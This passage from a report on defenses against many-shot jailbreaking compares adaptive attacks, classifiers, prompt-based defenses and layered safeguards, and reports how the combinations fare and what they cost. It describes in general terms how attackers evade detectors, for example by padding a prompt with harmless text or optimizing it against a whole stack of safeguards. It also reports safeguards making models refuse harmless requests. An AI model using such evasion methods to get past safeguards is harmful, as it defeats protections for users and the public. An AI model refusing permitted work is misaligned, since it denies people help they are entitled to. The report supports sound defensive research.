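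Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text, for much the same reason that SafeEnd and the Cautionary Warning Defense put text after the attack. Fixed attacks on it and on Spotlighting, which marks the trusted parts of the prompt, had succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, but placing the developer's text last isn't enough to stop an adaptive attacker, at least when that text only restates the task. RPO adds text optimized to prevent harmful answers, which is closer to a safety warning, and it failed just as badly against adaptive attacks.

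Nasr and colleagues draw a lesson from image recognition, where training against a fixed set of attacks failed and only training that kept generating new attacks against the current model gave meaningful protection. None of the many-shot defenses uses the second kind of training. Anthropic, Meta, and Ackerman and Panickssery all prepared their attack prompts without optimizing them against the model during training.

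The filtering results are harder to apply to the best current classifiers. Three of the four detectors were small models, and the automated attacker could see the detector's confidence score after each attempt, which a commercial service wouldn't normally reveal. Anthropic's newer classifiers are much larger, and human testers rarely got past them. Even so, Nasr and colleagues also got attacks past several detectors combined. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

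An experiment on MELON comes close to measuring how much an attacker gains by knowing the defense. MELON detects hidden commands by running the model a second time on a different task and comparing its actions in the two runs. Attacks designed without knowledge of MELON succeeded 76 percent of the time, and full knowledge raised this to 95 percent. Secrecy would have helped the defender somewhat, but most attacks succeeded even without knowledge of the defense.

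A later paper, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), supports the general finding. It ran automated attacks of up to 500 rounds on models that were supposed to keep a secret. The strongest defenses that relied on the model itself failed after 247 to 277 rounds, so a test of 100 rounds would have made them look secure. An output filter let nothing through in 15,000 attacks, and output filtering also solved the "purple" problem. But a secret or a banned word is much easier to recognize than a harmful answer, so these results are a best case for output filters.

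*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks reduced the detection rate of existing jailbreak detectors to nearly zero. The detectors also raised more false alarms on harmless prompts that looked malicious, which limits how much developers can compensate by making them stricter. Some researchers now test their own defenses against adaptive attackers. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), for example, uses a second language model as the attacker, which reads each reply and revises its next attempt.

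### Which tests are missing

The table shows how each defense has performed against each kind of change. The results come from many-shot attacks unless otherwise noted in the cell.

| Defense | Reformatted | Off-topic | Composed | Adaptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary safety training, Claude 2.0 | Attack seems stronger (insults only) | Attack works if the shots are diverse | Stronger with one technique, mixed with suffixes | Not tested |
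| Anthropic's training on attacks | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Meta's training on attacks | Attack weaker on the 8B model | Meta reports good results on the 405B model | Attack stronger on the 8B model | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning with varied tags | Holds | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Tag removal | Holds for harmful questions, mostly fails for insults | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
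| MTSA and MUSE | Not tested | Not tested | Partial protection | Not tested |
| In-Context Defense | Not tested | Not tested | Little protection | Fails against suffixes in the "purple" test |
| Cautionary Warning Defense | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| SafeEnd | Not tested | Not tested | Holds against PANDAS | Not tested with an attacker who knows the refusal |
| Input classifiers | Not tested | Not tested | An altered attack got past Llama Guard 2 | Many detectors fail against other attacks; Anthropic's have done better |

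The plain attack succeeded less often against the Cautionary Warning Defense and SafeEnd than against any other added text, but neither has been tested against an attacker who knows its wording. This is the most important gap, and such a test would be realistic because the wording isn't secret. Anil and colleagues printed the whole warning in their paper, and Chen and colleagues released SafeEnd's code.

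SafeEnd has at least been tested against multi-turn attacks such as Crescendo, which can adapt to the defended model's refusals. But these attacks were designed for models in general, not for SafeEnd specifically, and Nasr and colleagues criticize running existing attacks unchanged against a new defense.

A better test would give attackers the exact text of the warning or refusal, let them revise their prompts many times, and measure their success at several lengths. It should also let them attack without any shots. A defense against many-shot jailbreaking can't be expected to stop every other jailbreak, but it should keep the invented examples from giving an attacker any further advantage. The defense would have succeeded if the best attack with 500 shots did no better than the best attack with none, even if both sometimes worked.

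## What each defense costs, and why developers combine them

Researchers have rarely tested defenses against many-shot jailbreaking on attackers who know how the defenses work, so a developer can't safely rely on just one. Combining several helps only if they miss different attacks, and each one adds drawbacks, such as more computation, slower responses, worse answers and refusals of harmless prompts.

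### Costs paid once and costs paid on every request

Most of the work in a training-based defense comes at the start. The developer has to build a training set, train the model and retest it, because changing the weights can affect any of the model's abilities. After that, the defense adds no computation to each answer. But the developer has to repeat the work for each new model. Any side effects also reach every user, such as the shorter replies from Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuned model.

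Added text takes little effort to write, but the model has to process it with every prompt. A 150-token warning makes a 300-token question 50 percent longer but a 100,000-token prompt only 0.15 percent longer. For long prompts, the extra tokens matter much less than any change the added text causes in the answers.

Before deploying a classifier, the developer has to train it, choose a threshold and test it, which can be a lot of work. Cunningham and colleagues put their system through more than 1,700 hours of attacks by human testers. Once deployed, a separate classifier adds computation to every prompt, while a probe adds very little.

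| Defense | Paid once for each model | Paid on every request | When attacks change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Data, computing, full retesting | No extra computing, but any change in style or refusals | Train and retest again |
| Removing role tags | A small software change | Almost nothing | Check for new labels |
| Adding text | Writing and testing the text | Extra tokens, possible over-refusal | Edit and retest the text |
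| Separate classifier | Data, training, choice of threshold | A second reading of the prompt, false alarms | Retrain the classifier |
| Probe | The same, repeated if the model's weights change | Very little computing, false alarms | Retrain the probe |

Classifiers are easier to update than the model because the developer can change them without changing the model's weights. Anthropic introduced a new classifier this way in mid-2026, after a jailbreak technique led the United States to put export controls on its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), the classifier blocked that technique in over 99 percent of cases.

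Maintaining a defense can also mean loosening it. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms. Anthropic kept the blocks on work that could also be used to cause harm, such as virology and toxicology.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

If attacks are rare enough, even an accurate classifier will flag more harmless prompts than attacks. In an invented example, a service receives 10 million long prompts a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is a many-shot attack. Its classifier catches 95 percent of attacks and flags 0.1 percent of harmless prompts.

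The classifier flags 95 of the 100 attacks each day. It also flags 0.1 percent of the nearly 10 million harmless prompts, or about 10,000, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged prompts are attacks.

If the service blocks every flagged prompt, 10,000 harmless requests a day go unanswered, but the model can still answer most of them if the service adds a warning instead. Suppose the warning makes the model refuse 5 percent of harmless prompts, also an invented figure, and attacks succeed as often as they did on Claude 2.0, 61 percent of the time without a warning and 2 percent with one.

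| Policy | Successful attacks per day | Harmless prompts refused per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defense | 61 | 0 |
| Warning on every prompt | 2 | 500,000 |
| Block flagged prompts | 3 | 10,000 |
| Warning on flagged prompts only | 5 | 500 |

Adding a warning to flagged prompts instead of blocking them lets through about two more attacks a day, but it also lets the model answer 9,500 harmless requests. The model may refuse more than the assumed 5 percent of flagged harmless prompts, because these probably look more like attacks than most harmless prompts do. But even if it refused half of them, it would still answer 5,000.

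Whether two more successful attacks a day are acceptable depends on what they produce. A developer might reasonably accept two more insults but not two more sets of instructions for making a weapon. The developer might therefore block flagged prompts about weapons and add a warning to other flagged prompts.

For half of the flagged prompts to be attacks, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 1 harmless prompt in 100,000. That is hard for one classifier to achieve, but a second stage that cleared 99 percent of the false alarms would leave only about 100 of them.

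The example treats every prompt separately, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting past the classifier, 14 attempts would give an attacker a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Those attempts would also put many flags on one account, which is much stronger evidence than a single flag. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes treating accounts more conservatively when the company assesses them as higher risk. However, a moderator who pastes in abusive messages every day would also collect flags.

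A service can also pass flagged prompts to another model. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a classifier was passing some of the hardest Fable 5 tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, in July, and users thought Fable 5 itself had become less capable. Anthropic later published scores for Fable 5.1 and for Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because of its cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks weren't about cybersecurity. In Anthropic's attack tests, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. These safeguards weren't built for many-shot attacks, but any fallback has the same weakness if the second model is easier to jailbreak than the first.

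### Who can use which defense

The choice also depends on who controls the weights and who assembles the prompt.

| Defense | Developer serving its own model | Company using another's API | Publisher of open weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Yes | Usually not | Yes, but others can undo it |
| Removing role tags | Yes | Depends on the provider | No |
| Adding text | Yes | Yes | Can only recommend it |
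| Separate classifier | Yes | Yes | Can only recommend it |
| Probe | Yes | No | Can only recommend it |
| Checking the answer | Yes | Yes | Can only recommend it |

A developer that serves its own model can use everything in the table. It has access to the whole prompt before the model processes it, can read the model's activations, and can combine evidence from many requests by the same user.

A company that builds on another developer's API has to put its own defenses outside the model. It can add a warning to the prompt, run its own classifier on prompts and answers, and limit how much text its users may send. A shop's customers rarely need to send its customer-service assistant a 70,000-token message. If the company caps messages at 2,000 tokens, an attacker can fit only six or seven 300-token shots into one, although shorter shots or a long conversation could hold more. The cap gives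 the company most of the benefit of a short context window without the developer shortening the window for everyone. The company still depends on the developer's training, so it should repeat its tests whenever the developer updates the model.

When a developer releases a model's weights, training is the only defense included in them. Anyone who downloads the weights decides what goes into the prompt and whether to run a classifier. They can also remove the training, which Zhang and colleagues did with only 100 harmful examples.

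Some researchers are trying to make safety training harder to remove. FAR.AI's research page *Stephen Casper* summarizes a test of 21 models against nine kinds of attack, and reports that "jailbreak-tuning", which fine-tunes a model on jailbreak prompts, was generally the most damaging. Someone who can fine-tune a model this way doesn't need many-shot jailbreaking. Training open models against many-shot attacks is still worthwhile because many people use them through hosting companies that don't want to remove the protection. These companies control both the weights and the prompt, so they have nearly the same options as the original developer.

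Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but *Life After Llama* reports that the company's newer model, Muse Spark, is proprietary. Meta can therefore put its own filters and instructions around Muse Spark, whereas it could only recommend them to people running Llama.

### The argument for combining defenses

The argument for combining defenses depends on their failures not being strongly correlated. Two defenses that each miss 10 percent of attacks together miss only 1 percent if their failures are independent. If they miss exactly the same attacks, they still miss 10 percent together, and the second defense adds its drawbacks without stopping any more attacks.

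Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two defenses that see the same prompt:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that each defense misses, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each defense misses 10 percent of attacks and ρ is 0.5, the pair misses 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5 percent. This is less than the 10 percent that either misses alone, but more than five times the 1 percent that the pair would miss if their failures were independent.

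Training and classification probably complement each other against the plain attack, because training that raises the intercept forces the attacker to use more shots, and more shots give a classifier more harmful text to find. An attacker who shortens the prompt to avoid the classifier has fewer examples with which to overcome the training.

This doesn't hold for long prompts made mostly of harmless text, which weakened refusals in Kim and colleagues' tests and detection in the *LongGuard* tests. Padding an attack with harmless text could therefore defeat both defenses.

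Only small experiments have directly tested combined defenses against many-shot attacks. In one, by Ackerman and Panickssery, adding tag removal to fine-tuning gave small gains over fine-tuning alone. Larger studies have tested combined defenses against other jailbreaks.

### CASCADE's test of combinations

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested 19 attacks and 15 defenses. Some of the defenses can block a prompt (input guards), some change it (input modifications), and some can block the answer (output guards). None needs access to the model's weights, so the study is most useful to companies that build on someone else's API. It includes the self-reminder and In-Context Defense, but no training-based defenses or many-shot attacks.

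The study had four steps:

1. Luo and Han ran the attacks on six models without defenses and picked five effective attacks of different kinds.
2. They measured how each defense, and each combination of the same type, affected answers to ordinary requests on three models. They kept the ones that did least damage.
3. They tested these against the five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, two older models that are easy to jailbreak.
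4. They combined the best defenses of different types and repeated the tests.

Each kind of attack got a fixed number of tries, from 5 to 80, and a request counted as jailbroken if any try worked. The table shows the average percentage by which each defense reduced the attacks' success rates, and how much it changed an answer-quality score and the average response time.

| Defense | Reduction in attack success | Answer quality | Response time |
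| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-Context Defense, then self-reminder | 30.5% | −13.9% | −0.88 s |
| Self-reminder | 18.1% | −6.7% | −0.51 s |
| Two input guards | 82.3% | −7.0% | +0.23 s |
| Two output guards | 83.7% | −7.4% | +0.13 s |
| Self-reminder and two output guards | 83.7% | −9.2% | −0.35 s |
| Two input guards and two output guards | 94.6% | −7.8% | +0.48 s |
| Two input guards, self-reminder and three output guards | 97.4% | −9.2% | +2.16 s |

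Guards stopped far more attacks than added text did, and using both input and output guards let through about a third as many attacks as either pair alone. Combining them lowered answer quality only slightly further, because the guards blocked many of the same harmless prompts. The largest combination in the table needs guard models with about 43 billion parameters in total, many times the size of a small chat model. The negative times for added text probably mean that the model wrote shorter answers, which would also help explain the loss of quality.

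Some combinations were no better than their parts. Adding the self-reminder to the two output guards lowered answer quality without stopping any more attacks on average. It cut the success rate of an adversarial-suffix attack on GPT-3.5 from 11 to 2 percent, but several other attacks succeeded slightly more often. Luo and Han suggest that changing a prompt can affect how an output guard judges the exchange.

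The order of the modifications also mattered. Applying In-Context Defense and then the self-reminder reduced attack success by 30.5 percent, while the reverse order reduced it by only 21.9 percent. Adding a third modification to the reverse order raised the reduction to 27.6 percent, which was still less than the best pair achieved, and lowered answer quality more.

The results also show correlated failures. Of the five attacks, SequentialBreak is the closest in form to many-shot jailbreaking because it hides a harmful request in a series of other items. On Vicuna, it succeeded on 19 percent of requests against the input guards and 56 percent against the output guards. If those failures were independent, it should have succeeded on no more than about 11 percent against both together. The measured rate was 20 percent, so adding the output guards to the input guards did not help in this case.

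Small differences in these results aren't reliable. The two input guards alone stopped two of the attacks completely, but 1 to 3 percent of requests succeeded when Luo and Han added output guards. An extra guard can't let more requests through, so the increase must come from noise or an inconsistency between runs.

Luo and Han then tried three recommended combinations on newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The largest combination stopped every attack on GPT-5.4-mini and all but SequentialBreak on Gemini, where that attack's success rate fell from 99.5 to 16.5 percent. This combination also refused about 8 percent of the harmless questions in XSTest, though neither model had refused any of them without it. A lighter pair of input guards refused only 1.2 percent, but another attack still succeeded on 57 percent of requests to Gemini.

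### Attackers who target the whole combination

CASCADE's attacks were fixed in advance, which favors the defender. Alotaibi and Ahmed instead let an automated attacker optimize its prompts against seven safeguards on Vicuna, separately and together. These were a text-probability filter, a check for odd tokens, two probes, an 8-billion-parameter guard model, a system prompt that encourages refusals, and a method that alters copies of the prompt and compares the replies.

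With no safeguards, the attack succeeded 74 percent of the time. The guard model alone cut this to 3 percent, and all seven safeguards together cut it to 2 percent, too small a difference to show that the other six helped. Those six together cut it to 57 percent, compared with 65 percent for the best of them alone. None of the four pairs the researchers tested did better than the stronger safeguard in it alone.

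The predicted failure rate for a combination was the share of requests on which every safeguard had failed separately. For the six safeguards without the guard model, the prediction was 47 percent, but the real combination did 10 points worse. A developer who tests each defense alone and estimates their combined effect from those results could also overestimate the protection.

The safeguards' failures were correlated, apparently because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, rather than because the safeguards work in similar ways. Without the guard model, the correlations between pairs ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, and two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62. Accounting for how easy each request is to get answered removed 71 percent of the average correlation. Choosing defenses with different designs therefore doesn't guarantee that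 they will fail on different requests.

Several of the safeguards also did almost nothing against optimized prompts. One probe blocked 89 percent of plain harmful requests but none of the optimized ones. Adding more layers like these can't improve a combined defense much.

The safeguards made the model much less useful to ordinary users. Without them, it failed to answer 8 percent of a set of harmless prompts. The worst single safeguard raised this to 39 percent, and all seven together raised it to 83 percent. The failures with all seven included 23 prompts out of 100 that the model had answered whichever safeguard was used alone. The system prompt and the altered copies seem to have caused new refusals when used together.

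These results come from an old 7-billion-parameter model, and the attacks weren't many-shot. A test on Llama 2 was less informative because the attack rarely worked there even without safeguards. The study still gives developers good reason to attack and measure the assembled system, and to drop any layer that adds refusals without stopping attacks. For many-shot jailbreaking, they would need to test each combination at several prompt lengths, with harmless long prompts as well as attacks.

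### What developers do now

The large developers all describe using several layers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 presents them as the same model with different safeguards. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. In a separate post on Fable 5, Anthropic describes accompanying classifiers that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity uses. The post also proposes a scale for jailbreak severity, which could help a developer decide when to block and when to respond more mildly.

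OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers around them, and later reviews activity for signs of misuse. It added classifiers to GPT-5.6 that detect cyberattacks from the model's activations, then put more work into training for the successor, GPT-6 Astra. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could have kept adding classifiers, so its return to training suggests that it doesn't regard the two as substitutes.

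Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, along with safety filters and "conditional system instructions". These instructions, which the system adds only under certain conditions, resemble the prompt-based method that Anthropic described in 2024.

xAI combined training with added text. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a system prompt that provides further protection on top of safety training. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) credits "multi-layered mitigations" with reducing the model's risks enough for release. For the earlier Muse Spark, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* acknowledges that the model was still susceptible to adaptive jailbreaks and prompt injection when working as an agent, despite several layers of protection.

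It is harder to tell how well these layers work against many-shot jailbreaking in particular. Anthropic and Meta both published many-shot tests in 2024, on Claude 2.0 and Llama 3, but the more recent figures cover broader or different sets of attacks. OpenAI's 91.5 percent is for cybersecurity jailbreaks of all kinds. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol "including across longer trajectories". This is encouraging, but a long series of real exchanges or actions differs from one prompt full of invented exchanges. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes tests with single-turn jailbreak templates. These could include many-shot attacks, which can arrive as a single message, but a combined result wouldn't show how often those attacks succeeded.

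Developers also differ in how much they publish about persistent attackers. VentureBeat compared three developers' disclosures on prompt injection and found that only one had published how success rates change between 1 and 200 attempts, and only one had published results with its safeguards on and off. It also cites a test of GPT-5.2 by the security company Promptfoo, in which jailbreaks succeeded 4.3 percent of the time at baseline and 78.5 percent over several turns. For many-shot attacks, the equivalent disclosure would be success rates at several prompt lengths, up to the longest the model accepts, with each layer of defense on and off.
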